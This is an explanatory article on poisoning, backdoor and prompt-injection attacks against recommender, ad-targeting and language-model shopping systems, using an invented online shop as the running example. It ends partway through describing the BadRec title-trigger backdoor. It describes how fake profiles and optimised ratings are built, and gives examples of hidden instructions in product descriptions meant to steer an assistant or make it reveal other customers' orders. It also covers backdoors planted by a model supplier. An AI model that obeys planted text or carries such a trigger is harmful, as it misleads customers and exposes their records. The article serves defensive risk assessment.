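# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on AI personalisation systems, and how they can expose customer records

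## How personalisation systems learn and where outsiders can write to them

A personalisation system is software that uses data about people to choose the products, content or ads each one sees. Recommenders, the most familiar kind, fill the "you may also like" row in an online shop and the home page of a video site. Ad-targeting systems pick an ad for each visitor as a page loads. Both use customer records, which are the data a company holds about each person, such as contact details, purchases, browsing and inferred interests. The software learns who likes what from data rather than from hand-written rules, and most of that data comes from people outside the company.

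Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, trace the security problem to recommenders' openness to outside data. A recommender needs a large pool of ratings, clicks and purchases from strangers, so its operator can't shut them out, and some will submit whatever data suits them. In one of the survey's examples, a company pays people a small fee per rating to praise its own products or criticise a competitor's. That kind of attack changes what customers see. Learning about the customers through the model is a different harm and is harder to achieve, though a thief who can log in and copy the customer table doesn't need the model.

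The example in this section is an invented online shop that sells household and health goods to 200,000 customers. Outside sellers supply part of the catalogue and write their own product pages. The shop retrains its recommender every night, advertises through an ad network, and runs a shopping assistant on a language model bought from a supplier.

### How behaviour becomes a choice

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on the behaviour of people with similar histories. In its simplest form, the system looks up neighbours. Bell and Koren's *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* describes estimating a person's rating of an item from the ratings of similar items or similar users. If a customer of the shop bought a bread tin and a dough scraper, their neighbours are the other people who bought both. If most of them also bought a digital scale, the scale goes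 to the top of the customer's list. The method can also compare products, treating two as neighbours if the same people tend to rate them alike.

Collaborative filtering doesn't need descriptions of the items it recommends, so the same method works for films or frying pans. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, count this as a major attraction. It also leaves the system open to manipulation, because an account with the right purchases is treated as a similar user, or neighbour, whether or not a real person is behind it. A fake profile is an account that someone creates to feed false ratings, clicks or purchases to a recommender (older papers call the use of such profiles shilling).

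Matrix factorisation replaces the lookup with a compressed summary. Imagine a table with a row for every customer, a column for every product and a rating in the few cells where one exists. The method gives each customer and each product a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, and chooses those numbers so that a customer's list combined with a product's list comes close to the known rating. The combination then predicts the empty cells too. Formally, the system solves

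$$\min_{q,\,p} \sum_{(u,i)\in K} \left(r_{ui} - q_i^{T} p_u\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

where

- $K$ is the set of customer–product pairs with a known rating, in other words the training data;
- $r_{ui}$ is the rating that customer $u$ gave product $i$;
- $p_u$ is the customer's list of numbers and $q_i$ the product's list;
- $q_i^{T} p_u$ is the predicted rating, which comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up;
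- $\lVert q_i\rVert^2$ and $\lVert p_u\rVert^2$ are the sums of the squared entries, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the system penalises large ones, so that it doesn't fit the quirks of the training data too closely.

An outsider can influence this formula by adding fake ratings to $K$. Each fake rating adds a term to the sum, and because all customers share the same $q_i$, that term can change predictions for people who have never heard of the product. One common method of solving the problem processes the ratings one at a time. For each rating, it computes the error $e_{ui} = r_{ui} - q_i^{T} p_u$ and updates the product's list to $q_i + \gamma(e_{ui}\, p_u - \lambda q_i)$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size. It updates the customer's list in a similar way.

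Suppose a model has two factors, the first of which is high for practical kitchen tools, and counts ratings as stars above or below a product's average. An obscure garlic press has factors (0.2, 0.1) and a real customer has (1, 0.5), so the model predicts that the customer will rate the press 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 stars above average. A fake account that has spent a week praising popular kitchen tools has factors (1, 0), so its predicted rating is 0.2. When the account rates the press 2 stars above average, the error is 1.8. With a step size of 0.1 and the penalty left out, the press moves to (0.38, 0.1), and the real customer's predicted rating rises to 0.43 even though that customer did nothing. Genuine ratings pull the press back on later steps, so a product with six ratings should be far easier to move than one with six thousand.

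Real systems add more terms. Koren and colleagues give each product and each customer a separate offset from the overall average. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that, and Joe, a harsh critic, rates films 0.3 below it, so the first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. False five-star ratings can raise a product's offset, and with it the predicted rating for every customer. Many shops also learn from implicit feedback, which includes purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. Faking a click costs less than faking a purchase. Koren and colleagues mention users who try to tilt the ratings and show how to weight each observation by confidence, but somebody still has to decide which observations should get less weight.

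Definitions of behavioural advertising vary, but they all involve companies monitoring what people do online and using the data to target ads at individuals, according to *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025). *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes the typical parties as an internet user, a website publisher, and an advertising network that serves ads on thousands of sites. The network stores a cookie, a small text file, in the user's browser. *Singling out people without knowing their names* (2025) explains that the cookie holds a unique code, which lets the network recognise the browser on any site where it serves ads, and that one visit to one site may leave dozens of such cookies. The network builds an interest profile linked to the code. For example, someone who reads a lot of legal blogs might see ads for law books on a news site, according to *Improving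 Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025).

Retargeting is narrower, showing people ads for products they have already viewed. The shop puts the ad network's tag, a few lines of code, on its product pages. When a browser opens the page for a kettle, the tag reports the cookie's code and the product, and the network then shows that browser ads for the kettle on other sites. The tag cannot check who is using the browser. Email matching works without the cookie. The shop uploads its customers' addresses in scrambled form, and the network looks for the same scrambled addresses among its own users. Networks combine these clues into an identity graph, a record of which browsers, devices and email addresses belong to the same person. A false link in the graph can attach one person's behaviour to somebody else.

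Language models have changed what personalisation systems take as input. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the language model produces the recommendations from those in which it helps an ordinary recommender, for instance by turning product descriptions into numbers or guessing a customer's interests from past purchases. Some systems of the first kind are agents that keep a memory of each customer and use outside tools.

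YouTube runs the first design in production. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes training an existing language model further on about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments and item codes that such models process. Half of the examples came from watch histories and half from information about the videos (titles, descriptions, captions and channel names). Each video has a short code that reflects its content and which other videos people watch alongside it. A final round of training taught the model to generate the code of the next video a user would click. Viewers can write to the training set by watching videos, and uploaders can write to it through titles and descriptions, which basic matrix factorisation would have ignored.

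A shop can also personalise suggestions without training a model on customer records. It puts a customer's purchase history into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. The model still processes the record, and *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that try to tell whether a particular person's history is in the prompt.

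### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

People often confuse these terms, but asking what the attacker changes helps to tell them apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks roughly by what the attacker controls.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training records so that the system learns what the attacker wants. For example, the seller of a garlic press might open 300 accounts, use each one to rate popular kitchen tools, and then have each give the press five stars. After the shop's nightly retraining, the system recommends the press to real customers. Deleting the accounts doesn't fully undo the attack, because the model keeps what it learned from their ratings until the shop retrains it without them.

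A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The word, item or pattern that activates it is called the trigger. Suppose the supplier of the shop's language model has altered its weights, the numbers set during training, so that any product with "hearth-tested" in its title goes to the top. Every other product ranks normally, so the model passes the shop's accuracy checks. To use the backdoor, the attacker needs a listing with that phrase in its title. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. They use "model poisoning" to mean tampering with the model or its code, which is one way to plant a backdoor. Poisoning the training data is another.

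Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction. It changes only the live input, not the training data. For example, a seller could hide a line in a kettle's description telling shopping assistants to recommend that kettle first. The attack can work within a minute and stops when the shop deletes the line, unless the assistant has already copied it into memory. According to NIST, the underlying flaw is that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The kettle example is an indirect injection, because a third party plants the instruction in something the model will later read. In a direct injection, the customer types the instruction.

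Nguyen and colleagues distinguish live manipulation from training-time poisoning by reach. Doctoring a listing or someone's browsing history sways one user's current session, while poisoning sways many users over a long period. This distinction fits older recommenders better than assistants, because one planted description reaches every customer whose assistant reads it. Their survey also describes profile pollution, in which the attacker corrupts a real customer's history, usually with a hostile web page that makes the customer's logged-in browser send requests to the shop. This attack needs a security hole in the shop's site, which limits its scale.

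NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Its few documented cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept updating from data the public sent in. Recommenders do the same, and Nguyen and colleagues state that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay face paid ratings daily. Posting a false rating is easy, but it may not change what the system recommends. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that the attacker usually can't see the training data or the algorithm, has a limited budget, and must keep the false records from standing out.

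### Three meanings of "exposing customer records"

In the mildest sense, exposing a customer record means inferring a fact about a person. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Attribute inference tries to fill in a sensitive detail of a record from the parts the attacker already knows. For example, someone might use a neighbour's public reviews to infer whether the neighbour also bought pregnancy tests. Both methods produce guesses with an error rate. The harm from a correct guess depends on who else is in the training data. If a shop trained its recommender on all 200,000 customers, membership reveals only that the person shops there, whereas membership in a separate model trained on buyers of nicotine patches reveals that the person bought them.

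Data extraction goes further by recovering the content of training records from the model itself. For example, a language model given the start of a passage about someone might complete it with that person's real phone number. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes extraction from model inversion, which recovers only the general features of a group. Inverting the shop's model would reveal the typical traits of patch buyers, but not any actual buyer's record. Extracted records need checking because language models sometimes attach a real email address to the wrong person.

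The third meaning is reading the database. An attacker can get the rows through a stolen password or an unprotected backup. A newer route is through the assistant. If it has permission to look up orders, a planted instruction may get it to reveal another customer's orders. Differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model, does not prevent this, because the record comes from the database and not from anything the model memorised.

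Membership inference produces guesses, so a claim of success needs a score. Carlini and colleagues define the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new one, and the attacker guesses which it received. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack flags as training data, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside records that it flags by mistake.

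Accuracy alone doesn't show the difference. The simplest attack flags any example the model fits well, because models fit their training examples better than new ones. Against an image classifier it was 60% accurate, but it identified no members when the false-positive rate was held to 0.1%. The paper also compares two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. In the shop, the first attack would expose 200 people and the second would be useless.

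Suppose the shop trained its assistant on the chats of 20,000 customers, and an attacker tests all 200,000 names. A true-positive rate of 10% with a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 2,000 correct flags and 180 wrong ones, so a flag is right about 92% of the time. An attack with a true-positive rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10% finds four times as many members, but it gives 8,000 correct flags and 18,000 wrong ones, so a flag is right less than a third of the time. Papers such as *LeakBoost* (2026) still use the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate as their main measure. Scores do not carry over well from one kind of system to another. *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a standard technique, training imitation models to learn what membership looks like, works less well on recommenders that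 are language models, and it proposes a stronger replacement.

### The shop's entry points

Wang, Yu and colleagues treat cost as a limit on every attacker but give no figures, so the estimates below are rough judgements of the effort an attacker would need at the invented shop.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What writing costs | What the writer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Anyone with an email address | Minutes for clicks; the price of the goods if only purchases count | The recommendations for that account |
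| Reviews | Any account, or buyers only | Minutes, or one purchase per review | The public review page and star average |
| Item descriptions | Outside sellers and catalogue suppliers | A seller account, then almost nothing per edit | The item's rank and its sales figures |
| Tracking tags | Anyone who opens the shop's pages in a browser | Almost nothing | The ads that follow that browser |
| Email matching | Staff and contractors who upload lists; anyone who types an address into a sign-up form | Almost nothing for a form; a job or a stolen login for a list | Campaign totals for those who upload; for others, only ads on their own devices |
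| Purchased models | The supplier, or whoever can swap the file before the shop downloads it | Skill, computing time and winning the shop's custom | Nothing, unless the finished model answers the public |
| Code | Developers, contractors, maintainers of outside software libraries | Months of earning trust, or a stolen login | Whatever the code can reach and send out |
| Assistant memory | The customer in the chat; sellers whose text the assistant reads | One message or one edited description | Replies, for the customer; normally nothing, for a seller |

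The last column separates manipulation from exposure. To learn something about a customer, an attacker needs to see an output that the customer's record influenced. The usual means is what NIST calls query access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its answers. Privacy attacks that start without inside knowledge rely on it.

Go back to the garlic press. Its seller rewrites the description and the press climbs the lists of 50,000 people. What comes back is a rank and a sales total, and neither number can be traced to any one customer's history. The seller has manipulated the shop and learned nothing about anybody. (Sellers who post their own parcels do know their buyers' addresses, but they would know those without an attack.)

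A fake account puts an attacker in a stronger position because the shop sends it recommendations. These are based on other people's purchases, so if the attacker can make one real customer dominate the account's neighbours (the customers the system treats as most similar to it), the list may reveal some of what that customer bought. A ranked list reveals less than a list with scores, but NIST notes membership attacks that need only the model's final label, so hiding the scores reduces the leak without eliminating it.

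Whether a purchased model can expose customer records to its supplier depends on where the shop uses it. A supplier could plant a privacy backdoor, tampering that makes a model capture or reveal the data a company later trains it on. If the shop uses the model only for internal stock forecasts, the supplier never sees its outputs, so the captured data stays inside the shop. If the model runs the public assistant, the supplier can pose as a customer and try to extract the data by asking questions. Malicious code that can read the customer database and open a network connection can send the records out directly. This is an ordinary break-in and doesn't depend on what the shop's models have learned.

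## Estimating how far fake customers can shift recommendations

The seller of the garlic press can open as many accounts as the shop's sign-up checks allow. The seller's gain depends on how many fake profiles get in and what each one contains. Researchers have measured the effects of both since about 2004, first with profiles built from simple rules and later with profiles that software tuned against a model of the recommender.

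### Profiles written by hand

A fake profile that promotes a product gives a top rating to that product, called the target, and rates some other products, called fillers, so that the account resembles a real customer's. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher, Burke and colleagues judge each method of building such profiles by what the attacker has to find out and how many accounts and ratings the attacker has to enter.

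| Profile | Ratings other than the target's | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random values centred on the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Values close to each filler's own average | The average for each filler |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for best-sellers, random values for the rest | Which products are famous |
| Segment | Top ratings for products that one group likes, the lowest rating for the rest | A few products that the group likes |

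None of the four requires seeing any individual customer's history. Even the averages are easy to get because, as the textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* point out, many sites display them beside the product. Random profiles require the least knowledge but have little effect.

The best attack profile depends on whether the recommender compares customers or products. If it compares customers, a fake account only has to count as similar to a real customer, and average and bandwagon profiles can do that. These profiles are less effective against a system that compares products, which predicts from the customer's own ratings of similar products, because fake accounts supply only some of the ratings that decide which products count as similar. Segment profiles do better because each pairs the target with the same few products. To reach home cooks, the seller would give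 five stars to the press, a pasta pot and a chopping board, and one star to a bath mat, so that people who liked the pot would start to see the press.

Suppose the shop predicts a customer's rating of the press by averaging the ratings of three real neighbours, who gave it 2, 2 and 3 stars. The prediction is 7/3, or about 2.33. Two fake neighbours then rate it 5. If the system averages all five ratings, the prediction rises to 17/5, or 3.4. If it averages only the three closest neighbours' ratings, and these neighbours are the two fakes and a real customer who gave 2, the prediction rises to 12/3, or 4.

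Many systems also correct for generous and harsh raters. The formula that Mobasher and colleagues use for this is, in essence,

$$\hat r_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} s_{uv}\,(r_{vi}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |s_{uv}|}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the customer's average rating, $\bar r_v$ is neighbour $v$'s average, $r_{vi}$ is that neighbour's rating of product $i$, and $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between the two people. If everyone's average is 3 and all similarities are equal, the answer is still 2.33 before the attack and 3.4 after it. But if the fakes hand out five stars so freely that their average is 4.5, each adds only half a star of enthusiasm, and the prediction reaches just 2.8. This is one reason for an attacker to include low ratings.

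Even a jump to 3.4 in the press's predicted rating may achieve nothing. If the shop recommends ten products to each customer and the tenth has a predicted rating of 4.1, the press won't appear in the list. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues make this point in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005). Most later work reports the hit rate, the share of real users who have the target in their top ten or twenty.

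### Letting software choose the ratings

Hand-made profiles take no account of how a particular recommender learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, turned the choice of fake ratings into an optimisation problem with two levels. The attacker proposes fake ratings, the system retrains on real and fake ratings together, and the attacker scores the result:

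$$\max_{\tilde M}\; R\big(\hat M(\theta^{*})\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\, M, \tilde M)$$

where

- $M$ is the table of real ratings and $\tilde M$ the table of fake ones, with limits on the number of accounts, the ratings per account and the size of each rating;
- $L$ is the recommender's training error, which now covers both tables;
- $\theta^{*}$ is the model that comes out of retraining, and $\hat M(\theta^{*})$ holds its predictions for real users;
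- $R$ is the attacker's goal.

For the garlic press, $R$ would be the sum of its predicted ratings over all real customers. A saboteur could instead set $R$ to the total change in everyone's predictions. Li and colleagues also combine the two, rewarding higher predicted ratings for the target and penalising changes to those of other items, so that the attack leaves little trace.

The attacker starts with random fake ratings, trains the recommender, and calculates how a small change in each fake rating would change $R$. The attacker then adjusts every rating slightly in the direction that helps the attack, cuts back any that exceed the allowed range, and repeats the process. A second version of the attack also pulls the fake ratings towards normal behaviour. In tests on MovieLens, a public set of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people, both versions moved the target more than random profiles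 did. A statistical test found a difference between the films rated by the first version's accounts and normal choices (p < 0.05), but no clear difference for the second version (p around 0.7).

To run these calculations, the attacker needs the algorithm, its settings and every rating in $M$. Li and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. That is reasonable for the algorithm, which an insider could reveal, but much less so for the ratings, because anyone who holds every rating at the shop already holds a large part of its customer records and would have little reason to use them to promote a product. Full-knowledge results are best read as an upper limit on what an outsider could do.

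*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack designed to maximise the hit rate, the share of people whose recommendation list includes the target product. The number of people changes only in whole steps, so it doesn't show the software which way to adjust the fake ratings. The attack therefore replaces the hit rate with a smooth function of the gap between the target's predicted rating and those of the products already on each list. It then builds one fake account at a time.

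They also optimised the attack for 400 influential users instead of everyone. To choose these users, the attack uses an influence function to estimate, without retraining, how much the target's predicted ratings would change if one person's ratings were removed, and keeps the people with the largest effect. It then picks 20 fillers for each fake account, discards the ratings it calculated for them, and draws new ones around each filler's average rating. The resulting profiles are close to the average profile of 2005, but with better-chosen fillers.

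On a Yelp dataset with 11,534 users, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of that number (about 58 accounts) raised the share of users who had the average target item in their top ten recommendations from 0.15% (about 17 people) to 22.6% (about 2,600). The much-quoted figure of 150 times more people comes from this result. On Amazon music ratings, the same proportion of fake users raised the share about 90-fold.

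Most of the 150-fold increase comes from a tiny starting hit rate and a recommender that was easy to manipulate, rather than from the influence function. In the same Yelp test, the two attacks from 2016 raised the hit rate 108 and 117 times, and a version of the new attack that optimised for all users did slightly better than the one with influential users (23.0%). The attacker also knew every rating and setting. When Fang and colleagues removed the accounts that a fake-user detector had flagged, the hit rate fell to 4.7%, though they had trained the detector on examples of this attack.

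Their derivation is useful to a defender for another reason. It gives the rate at which a product's list of numbers $q_i$ moves as a fake account changes its rating $\tilde r_i$:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial \tilde r_i} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u} p_u p_u^{T} + z z^{T}\Big)^{-1} z$$

Here $z$ is the fake account's list of numbers, $p_u$ is a real customer's, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the sum runs over the real customers who rated the product. In the simplest case, every account has a single factor equal to 1. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the product has six real ratings, raising the fake rating by one star moves the product's factor by 1/7.1, or 0.14. With 6,000 real ratings, it moves by 0.00017, about 850 times less. In this kind of recommender, the ratio of fake accounts to the product's real raters matters at least as much as the fakes' share of all users, which is the figure the papers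 quote.

### Fewer accounts and unknown recommenders

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, set out to reduce the number of fake accounts an attack needs. They describe 1% of the user base as the usual requirement, although Fang and colleagues had already reported a 6.4% hit rate on Yelp with 0.3%. Their method first promotes a second product. If home cooks have no interest in the garlic press but would readily accept a certain chopping board, the attacker promotes the board and creates fake accounts that appear to have bought both. The recommender learns to associate the two, so the press rises in the recommendations along with the board. Mao and colleagues call the board a "trigger item", by analogy with backdoors, but it only links the press to home cooks during training and doesn't activate anything later.

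The attacker doesn't need to know the shop's recommender. The method works as follows:

1. Train a substitute model on whatever part of the data is public.
2. For each possible bridge product, take one step of optimisation towards promoting it and record how far the attack's error falls. Choose the product with the largest fall.
3. Create fake profiles that contain both products along with random others.
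4. Adjust the profiles repeatedly, giving equal weight to promoting the bridge and promoting the target.

Searching all 20,679 products in the Amazon Books data for a bridge took nearly three and a half hours. Searching only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

Mao and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets (Amazon Books, Amazon Arts, the Steam games store and MovieLens) and three recommenders. On Books, with a matrix factorisation model, ten fake accounts raised the target's top-20 hit rate within the group it was aimed at from zero to 1.14%, and five raised it to 0.38%. An older attack scored zero in both cases. Ten and five accounts are 0.1% and 0.05% of the users in the half of the data that the attacker worked from, and about half those percentages of all 21,965 users.

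The numbers of people are also small. Every Books score in the main comparison is a multiple of 0.0952%, which would be consistent with a test group of about 1,050 people in which each person adds one step to the score. If so, ten fake accounts reached 12 people and five reached 4. The MovieLens results are weaker still. A single fake account, the most that a 0.05% budget allowed, raised the hit rate from 5.82% to 6.20%, which is a smaller difference than the one between two runs of the same recommender with no attack (5.36% and 5.82%).

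The older attack's scores of zero also need careful interpretation. In a later test on Books with randomly chosen target users, it scored 0.15% with five accounts against 0.19% for IndirectAD, a difference well within the spread between runs. With ten accounts, the gap was clearer, at 0.31% against 0.74%. The indirect route therefore probably helps. A handful of accounts can put a product in front of a few people who would not otherwise have seen it, but the evidence for a large effect at 0.05% is weak.

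Attacks built on a substitute model have to transfer, meaning they must still work on a recommender the attacker has never seen. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much weaker they can become. An existing attack, tuned on one matrix factorisation model, raised the target items' hit rate by 32% on that model. The rise was between 16% and 22% on three other recommenders trained on the same poisoned data, because the fake profiles were tuned to quirks of the substitute.

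Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a third level to the problem:

$$\min_{\tilde M}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^{*}+\delta)$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is again the substitute after retraining and $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the attack succeeds. After each retraining, the method looks for a small change $\delta$ to the substitute's numbers that hurts the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against that worst case. Profiles that survive it depend less on one exact model. The theory assumes that the real recommender lies close to the substitute, which is plausible for systems that learn similar lists of numbers and harder to defend for very different designs.

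Xie and colleagues tested attacks with 1% fake users on three datasets and five recommenders, averaging the results over ten runs. They counted a hit when at least one of five target items appeared in a user's top 20. For a recommender trained to rank MovieLens films, the hit rate was 2.9% without an attack, 3.3% with an existing attack and 4.3% when SharpAP was added to it. These rates correspond to roughly 177, 200 and 261 people, and each attack used 60 fake accounts. On Amazon-book, the largest dataset, the strongest combination used 526 fake accounts to get a target into the top 20 of about 21 to 48 more people, depending on the recommender. The method assumes that the attacker has the real interaction data and doesn't know only the model.

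The table converts each share into accounts at the running shop, which has 200,000 customers.

| Test | Fake accounts in the test | Same share at the shop | Hit rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-function attack, Yelp, 0.5% | 58 | 1,000 | 0.15% to 22.6% (top ten) |
| IndirectAD, Amazon Books, 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 0% to 1.14% (top 20, chosen group) |
| IndirectAD, Amazon Books, 0.05% | 5 | 100 | 0% to 0.38% (top 20, chosen group) |
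| SharpAP, MovieLens, 1% | 60 | 2,000 | 2.9% to 4.3% (top 20, any of five targets) |
| SharpAP, Amazon-book, 1% (best case) | 526 | 2,000 | 0.16% to 0.25% (top 20, any of five targets) |

The results in the last column vary far more with the test than with how clever the attack is. Two of these papers tested the same 2016 attack with 1% fake users. Fang and colleagues report that it raised the hit rate from 0.15% to 41.6% on Yelp, while Xie and colleagues report a rise from 6.1% to 6.7% on MovieLens. A likely reason is how the recommenders treat missing data. The Yelp model learned only from existing star ratings, so a few dozen fakes could outnumber a product's real raters. The MovieLens model learned from yes-or-no interactions and counted each film a person had not chosen as weak evidence against it, so thousands of real users influence each film's ranking. A shop assessing its own risk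 should first find out which kind of recommender it runs.

In a federated recommender, each customer's device keeps the history, trains locally and sends the server only proposed changes to the model. An attacker who controls a device can write those changes directly and doesn't need to invent believable purchases. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) aimed such an attack at people who had used certain products, as a supplement seller might target buyers of walking sticks. On MovieLens, with 0.1% of users malicious (about six people), the promoted items reached the top five recommendations for everyone in the targeted group but for only 3.8% of other users. Having the server take the median of the proposed changes stopped the attack at that scale. This defence failed once attackers made up 1% or more of users, and it made the recommendations noticeably worse. The running shop trains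 centrally, so this attack concerns it only if it moves training onto customers' phones.

### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from old public datasets. The researchers add fake rows to a file, retrain a model on their own computers and count hits. These experiments leave out the sign-up checks that might block fake accounts and the money an attacker would spend on fake purchases. Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where bot detection and checks on the timing of activity would also apply. In 2021 Tzeng and co-workers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette called existing attacks impractical against real social websites, although they had worked on offline data.

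The cost of purchases alone can change the estimate. Suppose the shop's recommender learns only from completed orders, and the seller copies the Yelp design with 20 fillers per account at $15 each. Each account then costs $300, so 100 accounts cost $30,000 and 1,000 cost $300,000. The order for the press itself adds little more than the shop's commission, because the seller is paying itself. If the recommender learns from clicks instead, the same profiles cost almost nothing. If it learns from orders and keeps learning from those that are returned, the seller can get most of the money back through refunds without losing the effect on recommendations.

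The offline tests can also understate an attack's effect. Most of them add numerical ratings without text, while real shops also show written reviews, which persuade people directly. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes fake profiles with generated text that justifies each rating. It argues that existing attack methods are still far from practical, and that testing with them may therefore make recommenders look more robust than they are.

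Evidence from live sites is scarcer. Mao and colleagues cite two demonstrations. In 2013 Xing and colleagues used profile pollution, which corrupts real users' histories, against YouTube, Google and Amazon. In 2017 Yang and colleagues attacked sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp with fake co-visits, which make it look as though the same people view two items. Both show that live recommenders have responded to false behaviour, and the trade in paid ratings shows that sellers are willing to pay for it. Neither demonstration shows how many customers a seller with a given budget could reach today.

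None of these attacks, by itself, gives the attacker personal data. Using fake profiles to learn a real person's history requires a different attack design and a different measure of success. A shop that finds 500 fake accounts promoting a product has a problem with its rankings, but it has no reason, from that evidence alone, to tell customers that someone has taken their records.

### Running the test on a copy of the shop

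The shop can settle many of these doubts for itself, because it has the real data, the real recommender and the real filters. A reasonable test goes like this:

1. Copy the training code, its settings and one night's data to a machine with no connection to the live site. The copy contains customer records, so it needs the same access limits as the original.
2. Retrain without any attack about ten times, changing only the random starting values, and record how many customers see each target. This gives the normal spread.
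3. Choose several targets at each level of popularity, from new products to best-sellers.
4. Add 20, 100, 200, 1,000 and then 2,000 fake accounts. Start with bandwagon and segment profiles, which need only public knowledge. Go on to optimised profiles built from the public reviews, and finish with full knowledge as a worst case.
5. Send the fake accounts through the same sign-up, payment and fraud checks as real ones, and note how many survive. Retrain several times with the survivors and compare.
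6. Delete the fakes, retrain, and confirm that the lists return to normal.

The main result is the number of real customers who see the target product in their recommendations because of the attack. The team should break this number down by customer group and record which products the target displaced. Dividing the attacker's cost by this number gives a cost per customer that a manager can compare with ordinary advertising.

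Suppose the $15 garlic press is recommended to between 380 and 520 customers in the ten clean runs, with an average of 450. A run with 100 bandwagon accounts gives 540, which is barely outside the normal spread and needs repeating. Runs with 1,000 optimised accounts give about 9,000, a clear effect. At $300 an account, though, the seller pays about $35 for each extra person who sees the press. The shop could tolerate that risk while it trains its recommender on paid orders, but should run the test again before it starts training on clicks.

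Some results are misleading. A rise from 2 customers to 300 is 150-fold but may still not matter to a shop of this size. Average predicted ratings can rise without the product entering anyone's list. Overall accuracy is an unreliable sign of an attack, since Burke and colleagues note that an effective attack may not reduce it noticeably. A site-wide hit rate can hide an attack on a small group, as the federated example shows, so the team should look at buyers of medicines or baby goods separately. Tests that target only popular products miss those with few real ratings, where fakes can most easily outnumber real ratings. However, these less popular products also start further from the top of the list, and Xie and colleagues found them harder to move onto it. In one test on MovieLens, the hit rate for unpopular films rose from 0.26% to 0.53%, while the rate for popular ones rose from 8.7%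 to 12.2%.

A failed attack proves little if the team built it on a simplified stand-in for the shop's recommender, because it may have failed only because it didn't transfer to the real one. The full-knowledge run in step 4 guards against this. If that run can't shift recommendations of the press with 2,000 accounts, the shop has good reason to spend its effort elsewhere. If it succeeds but the public-knowledge runs fail, the shop's safety depends partly on keeping its interaction data private.

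## Checking language-model recommenders for hidden triggers and planted text

Renaming a product has no direct effect on a recommender that learns only from ratings, but a recommender built on a language model takes the title as input, and often the description, tags and reviews too. The people who write that text therefore supply part of the model's input and, if the shop trains on it, part of its training data.

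Planted text can stay in the system in three places. It can enter the training data and change the model's weights. It can sit in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of product texts from which the system copies relevant passages into the prompt at each request. It can also enter the memory that an assistant keeps about a customer between sessions. *VirusCascade* (2026) similarly sorts published attacks on recommenders into fake interactions, altered text and corrupted agent memory.

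### BadRec: a trigger in the title

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, describe BadRec, an attack that plants a backdoor through item titles. In their example, an engineer at a large retailer plants the trigger and sells it to merchants. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker inserts the trigger into the titles of several items.
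2. The attacker creates fake users, whose histories are random clicks or copies of real users' histories.
3. Each fake user's next choice, which is the answer the model learns to predict, is one of the marked items.
4. The system trains on real and fake examples together. The fake histories have nothing in common except a marked title at the end, so the model learns to pick any title with the trigger, whatever the user's tastes.
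5. A merchant adds the trigger to another item's title, and the system recommends that item. Titles without the trigger get normal treatment.

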